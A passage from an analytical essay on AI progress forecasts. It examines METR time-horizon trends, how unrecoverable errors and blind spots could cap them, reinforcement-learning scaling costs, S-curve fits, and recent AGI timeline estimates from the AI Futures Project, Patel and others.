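| November 2026 | 3.6 months | 10 times | 1.7 years |

Starting from November 2026, the fastest trend reaches a working year in spring 2028 and the slowest in early 2030. The fast estimates use recent data, which is sensible if progress has changed speed, but they depend on fewer models. In March, METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, so the January figures may be slightly off.

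### What the trend implies about errors

If the hazard rate is constant, doubling the horizon means halving the hazard rate. The longest horizon grew from about 1 hour in February 2025 to about 12 hours in February 2026, when METR measured Claude Opus 4.6. On that assumption, the hazard rate fell about twelvefold in a year.

Hamilton's reanalysis suggests that the hazard falls during a task, which would make the improvement smaller. If the hazard is constant, the failure rate on one-hour tasks dropped from 50% to about 6%. Under a Weibull curve with κ = 0.6, it dropped only to about 14%. In either case, the agents may have made fewer mistakes or repaired more of them, and the horizon doesn't show which.

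Now suppose that some of the hazard comes from unrecoverable errors, at a rate u that never changes. Even if developers eliminated every other cause of failure, the 50% horizon could not exceed C = ln 2 / u. If T is the horizon the agent would have without unrecoverable errors, its actual horizon H is given by

1/H = 1/T + 1/C.

If u is 1% per hour of human work, the cap is about 69 hours. The next table shows how this cap would affect the measured horizon as T grows.

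| Horizon without unrecoverable errors | Measured horizon |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 59 minutes |
| 12 hours | 10 hours |
| 40 hours | 25 hours |
| 160 hours | 48 hours |
| 640 hours | 63 hours |

At 12 hours, the cap shortens the agent's horizon by less than two hours. Nobody could detect a difference that small in METR's data, where the confidence interval for GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon ran from 5 to 40 hours. The trend would look exponential until the horizon came fairly close to the cap.

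The measurements set an upper limit on u, the rate of unrecoverable errors. A 12-hour horizon means u is at most about 6% per hour of human work, and a 40-hour horizon means it is at most 1.7%. This seriously constrains the objection, at least for the kinds of tasks METR uses. Unrecoverable errors were either already rare in early models or have become rarer since.

The second possibility is easy to overlook. The rate u applies to a single trained model, while the trend is drawn across different models. Every model on the chart could have its own cap and the trend could still continue upward, as long as each new model's cap was higher than the last.

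### Failures that the 50% horizon can hide

Blind spots may affect only some tasks, and METR reports a pattern of this kind. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, a GPT-5 agent succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Some of the consistent failures will be bad luck, since an agent with a 30% chance of success fails six runs in a row about 12% of the time. But running GPT-5 again would probably not have helped with most of them. Those failures might come from a blind spot, a missing skill or a problem with the task.

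An agent's 50% horizon can keep growing even if the agent consistently fails on some tasks. Suppose that an agent always fails on 10% of tasks, whatever their length, and has a constant hazard on the others. Its 50% horizon is 85% of what it would be without those consistent failures, and its 80% horizon is about half. Both double whenever the hazard on the other tasks halves. But the agent can never succeed more than 90% of the time, so it has no 99% horizon.

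METR doesn't report a 99% horizon, because measuring it would require many more tasks, most of them very short. It expects the trend at high reliability to resemble the trends at 50% and 80%. That is a reasonable guess if failures come from small risks that accumulate, but it would be wrong if a fixed share of tasks always fails.

The choice of tasks may hide blind spots too. METR's original software tasks are self-contained, with clear criteria that a program can check. Developers can use RLVR on similar tasks, and agents can often test their work as they go. A crash may let an agent recover from a kind of error that it couldn't recover from in an essay. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when METR judged their work as a whole instead of using automatic tests. METR later found similar exponential trends in other fields, but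 with different horizon lengths. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to vary by several orders of magnitude.

### Work that is harder to check

METR's November update included tasks that require judgement, such as designing new AI evaluations and scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring the arguments.

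According to the same summary, METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. The summary doesn't explain how this fits with the finding that no evaluation was useful. If the rating is right, it is evidence against a fixed ceiling on this kind of judgement, although we can't estimate a doubling time from two verbal grades.

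OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents succeed at its researchers' actual work. Between March and October, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Success varied greatly with the type of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run the models.

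These rates can be roughly converted into horizons with Hilton's formula, in which the success rate is 1 / (1 + t/T), where t is the task's length and T is the 50% horizon. If typical tasks in the two groups take 2.8 and 5.7 hours, both groups' results imply a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March. By October, the shorter tasks imply a horizon of about 2.4 hours and the longer ones about 3 hours. The horizon therefore doubled roughly every four to four and a half months, which is close to METR's doubling time, but it started from a much lower point.

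In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam draws a more pessimistic conclusion from the same company data at 80% success. He estimates an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after allowing for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, and about 9 minutes at Google. Projections based on METR's benchmark are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. He also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than projected.

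Naam's figures and the rough calculation above may both be right. With a 50% horizon of 2.4 to 3 hours, Hilton's formula predicts an 80% horizon of about 35 to 45 minutes, more than twice Naam's figure. Real agents seem to fail on short tasks more often than the formula predicts, which would happen if some share of tasks failed regardless of length. Blind spots could cause that, but so could missing context, such as an unwritten rule that everyone in the office knows. An agent can't learn such a rule through more inference compute, but it could ask a colleague.

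### What more reinforcement learning would cost

If running a model for longer becomes too expensive, developers might use more reinforcement learning instead. Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* compares the two using the charts OpenAI published with o1. On the AIME, 100 times as much inference compute raised accuracy from about 20% to 80%, but 100 times as much reinforcement learning compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. Each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute therefore added roughly half as many points. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning compute. OpenAI's later chart for o3 is roughly consistent with this, showing accuracy rising from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase.

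Developers could at first afford tenfold increases in reinforcement learning because it was a tiny part of the cost of training. In Ord's example, a tenfold increase from o1 to o3 might have raised the total from 1.01 to 1.1 times the cost of pretraining. But once reinforcement learning costs as much as pretraining, another tenfold increase makes the total 5.5 times larger.

The improvement from one numbered GPT model to the next used to require about 100 times as much pretraining compute. Ord also estimates that matching it would take roughly 1,000 times as much inference compute, or a million times as much compute for reinforcement learning. xAI trained Grok 4 on 200,000 GPUs, so scaling that up a million times would mean replacing each GPU with five data centres the size of the original. Writing in November 2025, Ord thought developers might get another jump or two beyond GPT-5 before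 cheap gains from reinforcement learning ran out. Further gains from compute would then come mostly from inference, which someone has to pay for at every use. Growing compute would therefore contribute less to progress than it used to.

*METR Time Horizons*, a post written after METR's January update, predicted that the fast growth in horizons would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of compute spending, though it still gave a median of three years to AGI. The doubling time of 3.6 months reported in November shows no slowdown so far, but the predicted period has another year left.

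Epoch AI replied to Ord that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls quickly. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million and cost about a third as much. Epoch estimates that costs generally fall very roughly 5- to 10-fold per year. If the fastest rate holds, a task that costs $50,000 when a model can first do it might cost $500 two years later. Epoch warns that the trend may partly reflect smaller models that do well on benchmarks but are more brittle in practice.

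Epoch also considers the evidence for the 10,000-fold figure weak, because the figure is very sensitive to slopes read from a few points on a company's charts. If better methods doubled the gain from each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute, 100 times as much compute would achieve the gain that Ord estimates would take 10,000 times as much. Epoch cites a study in which an improved algorithm had more than twice the slope of GRPO, though at a much smaller scale.

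If the next big improvement needs 1,000 times as much inference compute, and the cost of a given result falls 5- to 10-fold per year, then in about three to four years the improvement will cost what current performance costs today. Anyone willing to pay more could have it sooner. On this account, expensive inference delays AGI but doesn't rule it out. Cheaper tokens won't help, however, if blind spots have stopped performance from rising with more inference compute.

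### Do the data show an S-curve?

A ceiling would eventually bend the horizon trend into an S-curve, which looks exponential at first and later flattens. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, February 2026) argues that such a curve fits METR's data at least as well as an exponential. In a simple S-curve fitted to 15 leading models released up to November 2025, growth stops accelerating in June 2025, the inflection point.

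They also proposed a model with one S-curve for base ability (mainly from pretraining) and another for reasoning:

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning).

Because the model multiplies base ability by reasoning, improvements in reasoning can keep total ability growing after base ability levels off. Growth would appear exponential for as long as new inventions like reasoning kept arriving. The fitted inflection points were November 2024 for base ability and June 2026 for reasoning. The model's projection stayed close to METR's until July 2026 and then flattened.

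Later measurements are strong evidence against both curves. A simple S-curve reaches half its maximum at the inflection point. GPT-5, released two months after that point, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, so the curve's maximum would be about four and a half hours. METR's December 2025 estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was higher than that, and Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in the month the paper appeared.

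The two-part model can be tested by projecting the horizon forward from GPT-5's level. At one doubling every seven months, it would have reached about 7 hours in July 2026. In this model, reasoning was then around its inflection point and could no more than roughly double, so if base ability had nearly levelled off, the horizon would be limited to about 14 hours. A horizon of a working week in November is well above that, although METR had changed its tasks by then and the figure is second-hand.

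Ge and colleagues said that they wanted to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, and that new breakthroughs could keep growth going. Their fit also measured errors in hours rather than percentages, so the few most recent models had most of the influence. METR gives a good reason not to fit an S-curve yet. The early part of an S-curve looks like an exponential, so tiny changes in the data can move the estimated ceiling enormously. Forecasters therefore can't use these two curves to locate a ceiling, though the curves' failure doesn't show that there is none.

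### Skills trained in one by one

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel bases a forecast of slower progress on how developers spend their money. His *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025) describes an industry that builds practice environments to teach models to use a web browser or make financial models in Excel. People don't need to rehearse every program they might use. He argues that this training is pointless if models will soon learn on the job as people do, and that AGI is not close if they won't.

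Patel gives the example of a biologist who must decide whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher told her that this was a standard image-classification problem and easy to train for. Patel replies that her laboratory prepares slides in its own way, and that her job includes many small tasks like this, which change from day to day. Building a separate training process for each would cost more than it saved, so employers need a system that learns from a brief explanation or its own experience.

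This is close to the objection's second premise, applied to whole jobs. Developers can correct any particular weakness once they know about it, but the next workplace exposes another. Patel defines AGI as a system that can completely automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs. He expected it within a decade or two, and thought human-level learning on the job might take another 5 to 10 years.

His either-or choice leaves out some possibilities. A model that learns quickly from what is in front of it may need less training on the job, and Astra's success at unfamiliar games shows that some learning of this kind already works. Patel concedes that teaching common tools once during training can also be efficient. A commenter under the post suggested that a large group of agents could identify the skills they lacked and build the training environments themselves. Each skill might take a thousand times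 as much data as a person needs, but thousands of copies could collect it. The commenter accepted that this wouldn't work for something like winning a war, which nobody can practise a thousand times.

Patel also considered the reply that developers only need to build automated AI researchers, which can then solve the rest. The most aggressive current forecasts depend on this reply, but Patel found it very implausible that systems without a child's ability to learn would discover how to build that ability.

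### Current forecasts and what they assume

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, originally used METR's time horizon to estimate when AI would automate coding. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026), Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead acknowledged two large weaknesses in this method: nobody knows what horizon an automated coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough, and people disagree about how far the trend should accelerate.

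They now prefer a method based on how much AI speeds up software engineers. In Kokotajlo's version, engineers work twice as fast with AI as without it, so the gain over normal speed is 1. That gain doubles every five months, and full automation corresponds to 20 times normal speed, or a gain of 19. Getting from 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives a forecast of May 2028. The method doesn't include an estimate of how errors accumulate, but it depends on people judging their own speed correctly.

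In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues made their AGI timelines much shorter, mainly because of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues' *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) concludes that AI alone has raised the pace of progress to about 1.7 times its historical rate. Even their most aggressive August forecast had given less than a 4% chance of this happening by November.

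An Automated Coder is an AI that a leading company would keep over its human software engineers if it had to choose. A Superhuman AI Researcher is an AI that the company would keep over a team of the world's best human researchers. Top-Expert-Dominating AI is better than the best human experts at virtually all tasks and could automate all white-collar work. The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees that a Superhuman AI Researcher could arrive in 2027 but puts the chance below 50%.

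| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, August 2026 | Automated Coder | Median November 2027 (80% range: January 2027 to April 2030) |
| Halstead, August 2026 | Automated Coder | Median January 2029 (January 2027 to January 2050) |
| Lifland, August 2026 | Automated Coder | Median January 2030 (June 2027 to October 2070) |
| AI Futures, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027 |
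| AI Futures, November 2026 | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | 35% to 65% chance before 2028 |
| Zvi, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Under 50% in 2027 |
| Patel, December 2025 | AI that automates 95% of knowledge-work jobs | Within a decade or two |

The August forecasts assume development goes as fast as technically feasible, and the November ones assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. Patel's forecast is almost a year older than the other November forecasts, and Zvi lists him among those who have since updated.

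Outsiders can't check the most important evidence behind the November forecasts, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration. If they are right, AI's own contribution is smaller than the 1.7 times figure implies, and progress could slow when spending does.

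Lifland and colleagues tried several simple extrapolations, which gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. One of them extends the recent improvement in "research taste", the ability to choose promising experiments and directions, in a straight line. The objection applies most directly to this extrapolation, because a program can check whether an experiment ran, but people often can't tell for months whether it was worth running. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested did the engineering well but made poor choices about what to do with their results. METR's tests of evaluation design suggest a similar weakness. Even so, AI judgement can improve without becoming perfect, and an AI company would only need it to be better than that of its human researchers.

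### What a forecaster should change

How far the objection should alter a forecast depends on which kind of inference scaling the forecast relies on.

Some forecasts might rely on running a finished model for longer. These need one model's results at several inference budgets and over repeated runs, rather than METR's trend across models. If a model behaves like GPT-5 and fails a third of tasks on every attempt, the forecaster should assume that more attempts won't help with most of that third. A forecast based only on this kind of scaling should put AGI much later, and perhaps shouldn't be made at all. This version of the objection does little to change the prominent forecasts, because few of them are of this kind.

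Training each new model to make better use of long runs has much better support. A forecaster can reasonably extend the horizon trend for software and other work that a program can check, while allowing for Ord's costs and Epoch's falling prices. For ordinary jobs, the forecast should start from measurements of real work. OpenAI's rough figure of 2.7 hours is about four doublings short of a working week. Those doublings add around 16 months if real work improves as fast as METR's tasks, but nearly four years if the horizon doubles only once a year. A forecaster who needs 99% reliability should widen the range further, since the 50% horizon gives little information about tasks that models always fail.

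The forecasts with the earliest dates for AGI rely on AI systems doing research and helping to train their successors. Blind spots matter to these forecasts if they affect a part of the research that nobody can check quickly. Suppose AI makes 80% of the work ten times faster and leaves the other 20% unchanged. Research overall would then go about 3.6 times faster, and it could never go more than 5 times faster, however good AI became at the first 80%. A forecaster who expects judgement to remain a bottleneck should therefore limit the predicted acceleration but not rule it out, because even 3.6 times the old pace would fit a decade of progress into less than three years.
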